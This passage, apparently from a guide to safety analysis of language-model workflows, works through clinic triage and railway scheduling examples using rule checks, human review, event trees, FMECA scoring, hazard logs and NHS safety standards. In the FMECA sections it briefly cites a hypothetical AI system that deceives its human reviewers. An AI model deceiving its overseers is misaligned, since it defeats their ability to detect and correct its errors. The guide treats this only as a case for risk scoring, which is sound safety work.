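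Rules about content have to examine the source text, because a rule that searches the summary for "chest" can't detect that the model left out a patient's tight chest. The same rule would catch the symptom if it searched the patient's message, but it would also stop a message that says "no chest pain" and miss one that says "it feels like an elephant is sitting on me". Gorenshtein and colleagues mention a system that failed to connect a patient's "liver gunk" with any medical term.

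The railway office could hold any email thread that names more than one line. This rule would have stopped the late amendment in the earlier example, where the model combined a new start time with the old line. It would also stop harmless requests that mention the neighbouring line, so the office would need to count how often this happens before deciding whether the scheduler can handle the extra work.

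The effect of a rule depends on what happens when a record breaks it. In the weakest designs that Gorenshtein and colleagues review, software stores the model's answer without checking it. In the strongest, software checks the answer, sends any errors back to the model, and stops after a set number of attempts. The median improvement over the comparison system was 9% for the weakest designs and 40% for the strongest. These medians come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show that rejecting answers caused the difference. The review is also inconsistent about the quality of its evidence, since its text rates all 21 studies as having a high risk of bias but its table gives only six that rating.

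In the studies reviewed, the checking loop involved waits of 2 to 88 seconds and costs up to 100 times higher. The loop can also hide an error. If the software rejects an entry because the tunnel is not on the down line, the model may change the line instead of the tunnel, producing an entry that passes the rule but is still wrong. A safer design sends the rejected entry to the planner with the request and the reason for the rejection.

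### Comparing with an independent source

A source is independent of an output record if whatever made the record wrong could not also have affected the source. The signaller's list and the crew's copy are not independent of the record because both come from the same entry. The maintenance plan is independent when the model made the error, but not when the planner copied a mistake from the plan into the request.

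In the clinic, the independent source could be a nurse. Wong and Wong propose using their triage model alongside the nurse's assessment to flag cases where the two disagree or the risk is high. The nurse's rating is independent only if she chooses it before seeing the model's. Having her rate every message this way removes most of the time saved, so the clinic might do it only for messages the model has rated routine, where an overlooked emergency would wait longest.

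Two separate judgements can be wrong in the same direction. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, physicians placed 129 children in the second most urgent of five levels, and nurses had given 81 of them a less urgent level. This shows that a nurse's agreement with a low rating is limited evidence that the rating is right. It does not measure how often reviewers miss a model's errors, because the nurses were assessing patients from scratch. If the nurse and the model disagree, the more urgent level should stand until a doctor decides.

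### Having a model check the record

The simplest safeguard is to have the model that wrote a record check it as well. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested this with ten models and 491 concepts, such as "drug–drug interaction". Each model produced an output meant to have a specified property, such as being a valid instance of a concept, and then judged whether it did. The researchers compared how often each model's judgment agreed with its output and how often the model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

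Across ten models, those that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more of the confirmed mistakes. This correlation means that a model's approval of its own answer is poor evidence that the answer is correct, though it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. A model that overlooked the tight chest once may well overlook it again when asked whether "routine" was right.

Using a different model as the checker helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. The clinic can measure this by collecting wrong records from the first model and counting how many the checker accepts. The checker's accuracy on ordinary messages would not measure it, because most of those messages are easy for both models.

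#### Flags with a statistical limit

A checking model usually returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for sending a case to a reviewer. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose that threshold so that the share of missed errors stays below a target. The system puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

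To set the threshold for red flags, the team first needs a calibration set of documents in which the unsupported sentences are known. A checking model scores the support for each sentence, and the software flags every sentence at or below a threshold. For a given threshold, let R be the share of the n calibration documents with at least one unsupported sentence that gets no flag. The software chooses the lowest threshold at which

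n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1/(n + 1) counts the next document as a failure. With 350 documents and a target of 15%, the threshold may leave an unflagged error in at most 51 of them.

Blue flags need two thresholds, one for how important a source sentence is and one for how likely it is to be missing. The system tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most text, and stops when the evidence no longer supports the target. The target is an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the average share of a document's omissions that get no flag. A target of 15% requires at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just below 5%, and a target of 1% requires at least 299. The calculation is the same as for a test without errors.

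On average, both limits held in all five collections of documents. The reviewer's workload varied greatly.

| Source text | Average length in sentences | Sentences flagged as possible omissions | Share of omissions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 90% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 15 (29%) | 89% |
| Records of hospital stays | 115 | 71 (62%) | 90% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) | 92% |
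| Notes behind discharge summaries | 359 | 236 (66%) | 91% |

For the longest records, a reviewer would still have to read 236 sentences, and the method failed to flag at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents. It looks more practical for portal messages and work requests, which are short.

Bedi and colleagues present the 15% limit as an illustration, and it is far too loose for missed emergencies. The limit applies to the average over all documents, so the misses could be concentrated in messages from one group of patients. It no longer holds if the documents change or if somebody adds another filter to reduce flags. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated threshold for missing content, the average share of unflagged omissions rose to between 19% and 50%.

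The method is also weaker when the labels and scores share errors. GPT-5 labeled the erroneous sentences in the calibration set, and the related GPT-5-mini produced the scores. In a simulation where the labels were wrong on the same sentences as the scores, unflagged hallucinations appeared in 27% of the discharge summaries instead of the permitted 15%, and in 16% to 17% of the summaries in two other collections. A clinic can avoid this dependence by having its own clinicians label the calibration set. In a small check against clinicians' labels, the flags covered 73 of 83 unsupported sentences.

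#### Correcting the model from inside

Other researchers have tried to correct a model's decision while the model is making it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Steerling-8B, a small model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can raise or lower the strength of each concept, which could in principle make the model give more weight to a danger it has missed.

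The model recognised 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The best of the main settings corrected 17 of the misses (20%) but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections (53%), so the total recognised fell to 39. Changing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections. The difference between the best main setting and the random changes was no larger than chance would explain.

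A second technique worked better on another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It shifted the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguished recognised dangers from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct detections, leaving 64 of the 144 dangerous cases unrecognised. At a much lower strength, it corrected five misses, while a shift in a random direction corrected seven.

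The team also trained a simple classifier on Qwen's internal activity to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, and it reached an area under the curve of 0.98. A clinic might therefore prefer to use such a classifier to flag cases and leave the model's answer unchanged. The score would probably be lower on a real queue, because a physician had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would already score about 0.83.

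### Having a person review the record

Bedi and colleagues also measured how many omissions people find. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They highlighted important content missing from the summary and edited the summary. Without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and averaged 11.4 minutes per review.

The clinicians knew they were looking for omissions and had time to do it, which made omissions easier to find. However, GPT-5 determined what counted as an omission, and clinicians do not fully agree on this among themselves, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion about what a summary needs.

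With flags, the clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, an increase that could be due to chance. The clinicians and the software combined marked 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. However, the clinicians highlighted only about half of the passages that the software had flagged as omissions, and they edited unsupported sentences about equally often with and without a flag. An automated comparison found that editing reduced omissions by similar amounts in both groups. The study therefore shows that flags show reviewers more omissions, but not that they improve the final text.

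#### Time, routine and fluent wording

Reviewers in daily work have much less time. In the Taiwanese hospitals, completing a handover document took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes before the model was introduced and 1.2 to 2.5 minutes afterwards, including the wait for the draft. Chen and colleagues also report the nurses' share of this time, but it is about 87% in every row of their table, which suggests that it was calculated from a fixed ratio rather than measured.

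The nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, month and shift. This could mean that they read carefully, that the drafts were poor, or that they preferred other wording. At Wan Fang Hospital in October 2024, day-shift nurses revised 51% of the drafts and overnight nurses 81%, although the overnight nurses finished faster. The team did not classify the edits or check the unedited drafts for errors, so a reader of its logs cannot tell a correct draft from one that nobody read closely.

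Neither study varied the time available or the wording of the drafts, so neither measured how much haste or fluent prose adds to the misses. Both probably have an effect. For example, a reader is less likely to check the source when a sentence is fluent than when it is awkward or incomplete. Routine matters too, because after weeks of correct records people tend to trust the next one, a habit known as over-reliance or automation bias. The clinic's model under-triages 40 of 200,000 messages a year, or one in 5,000, so a nurse who checks 100 records a day would meet such an error about once every 50 working days.

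The clinic can measure its own miss rate by planting errors. It could take 60 urgent messages, remove the decisive symptom from each summary, set the urgency to routine and mix these records into the nurses' normal work. A colleague who knows which records are false makes sure that none affects a patient. If the nurses miss 15 of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 25%, with a plausible range of about 16% to 37%. The miss rate for real errors may be higher, because planted errors arrive more often and keep people alert.

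#### What a reviewer needs to find an omission

A reviewer can check an invented statement by looking it up in the source text. An omission leaves nothing in the record to look up, so the reviewer has to start from the source and ask whether each important fact has reached the record. This has practical consequences for the screen and the procedure:

- The source text stands beside the record. In the railway office it is behind a link, which a busy scheduler may not open.
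- The reviewer reads the source first and forms a view before seeing the model's answer.
- A short list names the facts to look for, such as new symptoms, their onset and anything the patient denies, or the line, place, date and times of a job.
- The reviewer can reject the record or ask the sender a question, and has enough time to do so.

Reading the source portal message takes about as long as checking the record properly. Reading 200,000 messages a year at 30 seconds each takes nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time post. If the clinic cannot provide that time, it should not count the nurse's review as a safeguard against omissions.

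Even a reviewer who compares every word can miss an error of interpretation, such as the wrong date for "Saturday night". To catch that error, someone has to ask the planner which date they meant.

### Several checks in a row

Most workflows combine safeguards, and an event tree shows how much protection they give together. Suppose the clinic has a rule check that searches each message for signs of danger, followed by a nurse who reviews the record. Tested separately, each misses 10% of under-triaged messages.

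The tree starts with 1,000 under-triaged messages. At the first branch, the rule check stops 900 and lets 100 through. At the next branch, the nurse reviews those 100, and she misses more of them if the messages that escape the rule check are also harder for her to catch.

| | Independent checks | Dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the rule check | 100 | 100 |
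| Share of those that the nurse also misses | 10% | 50% |
| Missed by both | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |

By the harm-rate formula, the clinic's 40 under-triaged messages a year would lead to one serious harm every 25 years if the checks are independent, and one every five years if they are not.

Testing each check separately cannot distinguish the two cases. In the dependent case, the nurse misses 50 of the 100 errors that the rule check misses and 50 of the 900 that it catches, so her overall miss rate is still 10%. The clinic has to run both checks on the same set of errors and count how many both miss.

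Dependence between checks can come from the text, when a patient mentions a symptom so indirectly that neither a rule nor a hurried reader recognises it, or from a shared source, such as the faulty plan at Bookham. One check can also affect another, as when a nurse reads a message less carefully because she knows that software has already passed it.

Adding more checks of the same kind helps very little when they all miss the same errors. For example, a joint miss rate of 5% would arise if both checks always missed the same 4.7% of errors and each independently missed 5.6% of the rest. A third check that also missed that 4.7% would lower the rate only to 4.7%, whereas three fully independent checks would let through 0.1%.

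The clinicians' reviews in *CARE* show roughly whether people tend to miss the same omissions as the software. The flags missed 43.3% of the omissions, and clinicians working without flags missed 49.6%. If these misses were independent, about 21.5% of the omissions would escape both, and the observed figure was 21.0%. With flags on the screen, the clinicians still found about half of the omissions that had no flag, so there was no sign that they had stopped searching elsewhere. These figures come from averages over a few dozen reviews by three people who knew they were in a study, and tired staff doing routine work may behave differently.

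The flags in that study also covered fewer omissions than in the automated tests, where they caught about 89% of omissions in the same two types of document. The averages are not directly comparable, but a difference this large is a reason to test safeguards together, with the staff who will use them and on the screens where they will appear. For each safeguard in a sequence, the team's worksheet should then give the percentage of errors reaching it that it misses, because that is the number used in the event tree.

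## Scoring and ranking failure modes

Each error in an event tree needs its own measurements, so a team can use event trees for only a few of the errors on its list. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) covers many more. The team gives each failure mode a row in a table, scores it on three short scales and uses the scores to decide which failure modes to address first.

### The steps

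1. Divide the work into steps. *From the Operating Theater to the Pathology Laboratory* describes a team that split the transfer of surgical samples into six steps, split those into activities, and named the worker responsible for each one. The clinic's steps might be receiving, classifying, summarising, filing and reading a message.

2. List the failure modes of each step. The eleven ways in which a model's output can be wrong are a starting point, but the nurses and the portal need rows too.

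3. State the cause and effect of each one. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) recommends tracing effects both locally and at higher levels of the system. With text, the local effect is a wrong field, and the higher-level effect may be a patient or a crew in danger.

4. Score severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detectability.

5. Rank the rows by their scores.

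6. Act on the most important rows.

7. Score them again once the changes are in place. The hospital procedure in *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance* also includes a test of the redesigned process and a plan for preserving the results in the long term.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the same method without the criticality ranking, although many teams that score and rank failures also call their method FMEA.

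The usual ranking uses the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

With ten-point scales, the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. With five-point scales, it runs from 1 to 125.

A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to detect, which is easy to get backwards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an AI system that has learned to deceive its human reviewers, and calls detection "extremely low". On a ten-point scale, that should be a 10. A team that enters 1 instead makes the RPN ten times too small.

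### Two worked rows

The team needs written definitions for its scores, or each member will use their own. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, which analysed a COVID vaccination campaign, describes subjectivity in choosing and scoring failure modes as the method's main limitation. The team in that study set explicit criteria and had all its members discuss every failure.

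The scales below are invented. The severity scores loosely follow a Canadian scale reproduced in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, where 2 means a nuisance without injury and 3 can mean a hospital stay.

| Score | Severity if nobody notices | Occurrence in the whole workflow | Detectability: share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | Less than once a year | Under 5% |
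| 2 | Nuisance or extra work, no injury | About once a year | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | Injury or illness that may need hospital care | About once a month | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | Permanent injury | About once a week | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Death | About once a day | Over 80% |

The next table applies them to a unit error in each workflow. In the clinic, a parent writes that a baby is six weeks old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. In the railway office, a planner gives a location in miles and chains. A chain is an old unit still used on British railways, and there are 80 in a mile.

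| | Clinic | Railway office |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Summarise the message | Extract the location |
| Failure mode | "6 weeks" becomes "6 months" | "14 miles 60 chains" becomes "14.60 miles" instead of 14.75 |
| Likely cause | Most messages about babies with a fever concern older babies | The model copies the digits into a decimal field without converting them |
| Effect if nobody notices | A baby who may have a serious infection is waiting for a routine reply | The blocked stretch ends about 240 metres short, and part of the crew is on an open line |
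| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 3 |
| Detectability | 4 | 4 |
| RPN | 40 | 60 |
| Action | The portal asks for the child's date of birth, and software sends any fever in a baby under three months to a nurse | Software converts the units and shows the planner's original figures beside the result |
| New scores | 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 |

Severity stays at 5 because neither action makes the error less dangerous. The detectability score starts high in both rows because the wrong values look normal. A nurse sees nothing odd about a six-month-old with a fever, and a scheduler finds "14" and "60" in both the request and the entry.

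The new scores are only predictions until the team has tested the changes. In the car industry, where FMEA is routine, the German quality management body VDA QMC (2023) puts taking an action and confirming that it works in the same step. AIAG (2020), an American industry group that publishes a joint handbook with the VDA, adds the rule that a failure keeps its priority if nobody has acted on it.

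### The Geneva framework

Applying FMECA to text written by language models is new. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarisation. Half analysed failures such as omissions and hallucinations, but only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMECA to clinical summaries. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines compiled failure modes from the literature and brainstorming. The final version groups 14 failure modes into categories and scores occurrence, severity and detectability on five-point scales.

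The team tried the framework on 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model, had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. They agreed more in the second, when agreement was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on severity and detectability. If the team used the most common labels, "moderate to substantial" means a value between 0.41 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Good" has no single accepted threshold.

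The reviewers also gave the framework an average usability score of 79.2 out of 100 and were highly confident in their assessments. The score came from an adapted version of a standard questionnaire, so it is not strictly comparable with other tools' scores.

Four patients are enough to show whether reviewers can apply the list to real hospital records and which of its definitions confuse them. Any failure mode the reviewers found does occur, but four patients cannot show how often, because summaries of the same patient are not independent. With an average of nine summaries per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the survey-sampling formula described earlier implies that the 36 summaries give about as much information as seven independent ones.

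A small sample may contain no examples of a rare problem. Suppose one patient record in ten has a particular feature that can cause errors, such as two relatives with the same illness. If four records are chosen at random, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them has it.

The reviewers agreed more in the second round, which is encouraging, but practice and familiarity with the four patients may have contributed. Agreement also does not show that the scores are right, since reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will agree.

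### Failures that never reach the table

A ranking can distract a team from the failures it has not listed. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined this in an English NHS trust, where teams at two teaching hospitals had each carried out an FMEA in 2009 on how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The study compared the results with 22 relevant incidents from the trust's database.

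The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the incidents. Of the nine they had missed, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the sample. One of the few outside doctors who reviewed the tables also noticed that the teams had left out checks for allergies.

An omitted dose may be hard to think of because nobody does anything visibly wrong. The HAZOP guide word "no", applied to the step "give the dose", would have prompted the teams to consider it. The clinic can use the guide words to fill in the list of failure modes before scoring them, and check the list against past incidents and complaints.

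The teams' scores did not match the database either. They expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have overestimated, but the database is an unreliable check on their scores. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems detected only about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patient records.

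### Why the product misleads

After the action in the worked example, the railway row scores 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Suppose that in another row the model misspells contractors' names, which leads to queries about invoices. This happens every week, and the office catches most of the errors, so the row scores 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. The RPN therefore ranks a minor invoicing problem above an error that could kill a track worker.

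This happens because severity, occurrence and detectability scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The five levels could just as well be labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, since these preserve the order. The railway row would then score 16 × 1 × 4 = 64 and the misspelled names 2 × 8 × 2 = 32, which reverses the ranking although neither error has changed.

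Scores can be far out of proportion to the quantities they represent. In the hospital teams' ten-point scale, an occurrence score of 8 meant once a month and a 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 is therefore about eight times as frequent as one scored 8, but its RPN is only an eighth higher if their other scores are the same. If the clinic knows the actual frequency and the share of errors that safeguards miss, it can avoid this distortion by multiplying those numbers, as in the formula for harms per year, instead of replacing them with ranks.

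Bowles sets out further problems in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which Shebl and colleagues summarise:

- The scale has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the next number below 1,000 is 900.
- Very different failures can have the same RPN. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 120.
- The effect of a change depends on the other scores. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second.

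On the five-point scales used here, the 125 possible combinations produce only 30 different products.

An RPN can look plausible even when the scores behind it are wrong. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* used a radiotherapy clinic's records to score errors in the outlines that staff draw around organs before treatment. Occurrence and detectability were both 10, compared with published scores of 6 and 5. The clinic had recorded every flaw, including many that could not affect the patient, so a severity of about 2 fitted its records better than the published 6.2. The resulting RPNs are about 200 from the records and 186 from the published scores, which are close even though all three scores differ. A clinic that puts trivial and dangerous omissions in the same row of its FMEA table could get a similarly meaningless match, so it should give them separate rows.

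### Severity first

The usual remedy is to consider severity first. Quality Digest compares two manufacturing failures, one with scores of 10, 8 and 3 and the other with scores of 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second can only annoy one. Under an older car industry rule, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever its RPN.

The joint handbook has since replaced the RPN with "Action Priority" tables, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. The tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and the least to detection. SAE International introduced the same method in the 2021 edition of its FMEA standard. The US Veterans Administration's version of FMEA for hospitals, designed in 2001, uses four-point scales and a decision tree. Teams score detectability only for failures that the decision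 tree shows need further action.

Severity alone will leave the clinic with many ties, so it could proceed as follows:

1. Take every row with a severity of 4 or 5, even if the error is rare or a reviewer usually catches it.
2. Order these rows by the estimated number of harms per year. Where no estimate exists, treat the missing evidence as a task in itself.
3. Deal with the milder rows by their total cost in time and inconvenience, on a separate list.

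This keeps the misspelled names from competing with the crew's safety for attention. It also prevents a good detectability score from pushing a fatal error down the ranking. That score depends on reviewers, who can miss more errors when they are busy. However, the list of severe failure modes may be long, and a team with little time still has to choose between them on weak evidence.

### Khlaaf's objection

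Some safety engineers reject the method for AI altogether. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault tree analysis are unsuitable for such systems. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Her argument has four premises:

1. These techniques assume random failures of hardware. Engineers know what a part should do, and they have measured how often it fails and how long a repair takes.
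2. Software fails systematically, so only a change to the design or something comparable can remove the cause of a failure. Treating such failures as random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design fault.
3. Machine learning adds to the difficulty. Models are large and complex, they can behave unpredictably, and their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.
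4. FMEA targets defects in components, so it misses harm that emerges from the behaviour of the whole system.

Khlaaf concludes that analysts should build on frameworks for whole systems, such as the Department of Defense's standard, and define the conditions in which the AI system is supposed to work. She describes FMEA as a technique for components, for use within a wider framework that covers the system's behaviour.

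### How far a reply succeeds

Most of an FMECA table does not depend on failures being random. The row about the six-week-old baby is useful even with all three scores blank, because it links a specific error to a dangerous delay and suggests a change to the portal form. Khlaaf says systematic failures need design changes of this kind. Gutfraind and Bier include FMEA in their catalogue of strategies that work without probabilities.

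The occurrence score needs a frequency. For known text errors, a team can estimate one by counting them in a sample of real messages, with the limits described earlier. Khlaaf's alternative also needs one, since she ranks hazards by probability and severity. She calls estimating probabilities for AI failures an open problem and leaves it outside the scope of her paper. Her objection therefore applies to invented occurrence scores in any framework, including her own.

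A row can also describe a message instead of a component inside the model. *Toward a Human-Centered Uml for Risk Analysis* adapted the FMECA table to messages sent within a system, such as a command to set the air pressure in artificial muscles. Each row gives the ways a message can be wrong, the causes, the effects and the means of detection. An output record is such a message, so the team can list what could be wrong with it without understanding how the model computed it, although the team will know less about the causes.

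Khlaaf's point about the whole system is much harder to answer. When a correct amendment reaches the railway office after the signaller has printed the night's list, no field is wrong, so a table of output errors would miss the danger. The team needs STPA or a similar method to find it.

Some evidence on how the methods compare for software comes from *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The researchers trained 21 students in three methods and divided them into groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers pooled the safety requirements from all the methods and calculated the share that each method produced.

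| Method | Mean share of the requirements | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

FMEA produced about three quarters as many requirements as STPA in about four fifths of the time, so it was of some use for software. The three methods' shares of the requirements add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The experiment therefore does not establish how much an FMEA would add to a finished STPA. Each average also comes from only three reports on conventional software, written by groups of students with little experience of safety analysis.

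In the clinic and the railway office, FMECA is a reasonable way to organise errors that testers can recognise and count in an output record, if the team also analyses the whole workflow. It does not show that the list of errors is complete, and low scores are not evidence that the workflow is safe.

Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection scores fails when nobody can count how often a failure happens. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a deceptive AI system with catastrophic severity, "low but non-zero" occurrence and almost no chance of detection, and expects an extreme criticality score. But if severity and detection each score 10 out of 10 and occurrence scores 2, the product is 200, less than the 216 for a failure that scores 6 on every scale. The severity alone supports the paper's conclusion that such a system deserves attention, and the guessed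 occurrence score could only obscure it.

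## The hazard log, the safety case and changes to the model

HAZOP worksheets, STPA scenarios and FMECA tables describe a workflow as it was when the team studied it. The hazard log is a maintained record of their results, with one entry for each hazard. Britain's Ministry of Defence calls it a "live" document and expects its projects to update it whenever the system changes.

Analysts should keep a hazard in the log even when it no longer seems relevant. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, they should close the entry and record why, for example because the hazard is out of scope. The clinic might close an entry about feverish babies because its portal accepts only adults. If it opens the portal to parents a year later, the log will still contain the hazard's causes and safeguards.

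### One complete entry

This invented entry covers the clinic's main hazard and uses the earlier figures where possible.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An emergency patient is waiting in the routine queue |
| Harm | The patient dies or suffers lasting damage before anyone replies |
| Causes | The model overlooks a symptom late in a long message; the patient plays the symptom down; the portal files a new message with an older, routine one |
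| Versions covered | The model, prompt and portal form in use since 1 September 2026 |
| Initial severity | Major on the five-level NHS scale: one patient dies |
| Initial likelihood | 4 serious harms a year without safeguards (2,000 urgent messages × 2% under-triaged × 10% harmed) |
| Safeguards | Software searches every message for signs of danger and sends any match to a nurse; a nurse reads the full text of every routine message within four hours, including at weekends |
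| Evidence | The model under-triaged 12 of 600 urgent messages (2%); the team planted 200 under-triaged messages in the normal work, and the two safeguards together missed 10 (5%, plausible range 3% to 9%) |
| Remaining risk | Severity still major; 0.2 serious harms a year, or 0.04 to 0.6 if between 2% and 30% of the missed patients come to harm |
| Open action | The estimate leaves out misfiled replies; the portal's supplier must change the filing by 30 November |
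| Owner | The clinical safety officer; the lead nurse is responsible for the safeguards |
| Accepted by | The medical director, on condition that nurses keep reading the routine queue at weekends |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or before any change to the versions above |

The row for versions prevents anyone from using the evidence to defend a different model. A manager who wants to move the weekend nurse can see from the medical director's condition what depends on that shift.

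NHS England has a general template for hazard logs, but organisations use it in different ways. The consultancy Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that the contents of the "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" columns vary enormously, and that the standards do not define existing controls. This can mislead a clinic that copies risk grades from its supplier's log. The supplier may have graded a risk "low" on the assumption that a nurse checks every record, and the clinic may not have a nurse who does this.

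In its July 2026 guidance, NHS England said that example hazard logs for products that write notes from consultations were still in development. Its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, updated in January, gives 2026 and 2027 as the planned publication period. NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* provides a related public example, with the hazard log and safety case for a specification that connects decision-support software in urgent care. NHS Digital's safety group endorsed the work but left the clinical risk with the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software. A clinic can borrow the layout but has to work out its own risk grades.

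### From the log to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The clinic's main claim could be that its triage is acceptably safe for adults who write in English when it runs the versions named in the log. That claim depends on several others, and each needs evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
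|---|---|---|
| The team has found the main ways an emergency patient can be left waiting | The HAZOP and STPA records, and a year of complaints | A complaint that fits no entry in the log |
| The safeguards catch about 95% of under-triaged messages | The test with 200 planted messages | Real errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones |
| The remaining risk is no higher than before the clinic used a model | An audit of missed emergencies under the old process | An old audit that overlooked cases and so made the old process look safer |
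| The clinic will notice if any of this changes | The monitoring plan and the tests for new versions | Reports that nobody reads |

The last column gives a reviewer something to investigate, and the clinic should fill it in before someone else does.

The safety case also has to state the total risk, because ten entries with 0.2 serious harms a year each add up to two.

### The two English standards

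England has two standards for this work. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products. The clinic's software supplier knows how often the model misses a symptom in tests, and the clinic knows who reads the routine queue on a Sunday, so each keeps its own log and safety case. The clinic should ask for the supplier's before writing its own. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, states that updates to the log must be easy to trace through version control or timestamps.

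Both sides appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include running hazard workshops, judging the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted, and reviewing the log and safety case. At present the officer must be a registered health or care professional. This requirement is sensible because the officer has to judge what a delayed reply can do to a patient, but registration doesn't prepare someone to judge whether 10 misses in 200 are good evidence.

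NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Newer powers allow such a duty, and since February 2026 it can extend to IT suppliers, but the powers are likely to take effect only through revised standards. The 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 found that the standards did not cover AI governance, that monitoring after launch was too weak and that compliance checks were insufficient. The consultation that followed asks whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether the standards should accommodate frequent software releases, and whether safety officers should include people who are currently ineligible, such as experienced safety staff without clinical registration.

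Compliance appears to be poor. Chueng's slides in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cite research in which three in four digital tools that influence care in a typical NHS trust did not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or safety requirements. A missing document leaves the clinic without the supplier's half of the analysis, though the tool is not necessarily dangerous. Official documents also contain errors. NHS England's *National Imaging Registry (NIR) Supplier Deployment Safety Case (Template)* swaps the version numbers of two standards, listing DCB0129 as version 3.2 and DCB0160 as version 4.2.

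### Products that write notes

Version 3 of NHS England's guidance on scribing products, published on 29 July 2026, applies these standards. An organisation that adopts a scribe should appoint a safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and have users approve every output before anyone acts on it. The same requirements apply to pilots, which may last at most four months. NHS England also warns that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, which would be a lost expression of doubt in the earlier list of failure modes.

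On the same day, Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, set out which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a device, but one that suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without a clinician's input, is. A product's status depends on the purpose that the manufacturer states in its instructions, labels and advertising. Two scribes with identical functions can therefore differ in status if one manufacturer advertises that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a disclaimer elsewhere does not cancel such a claim.

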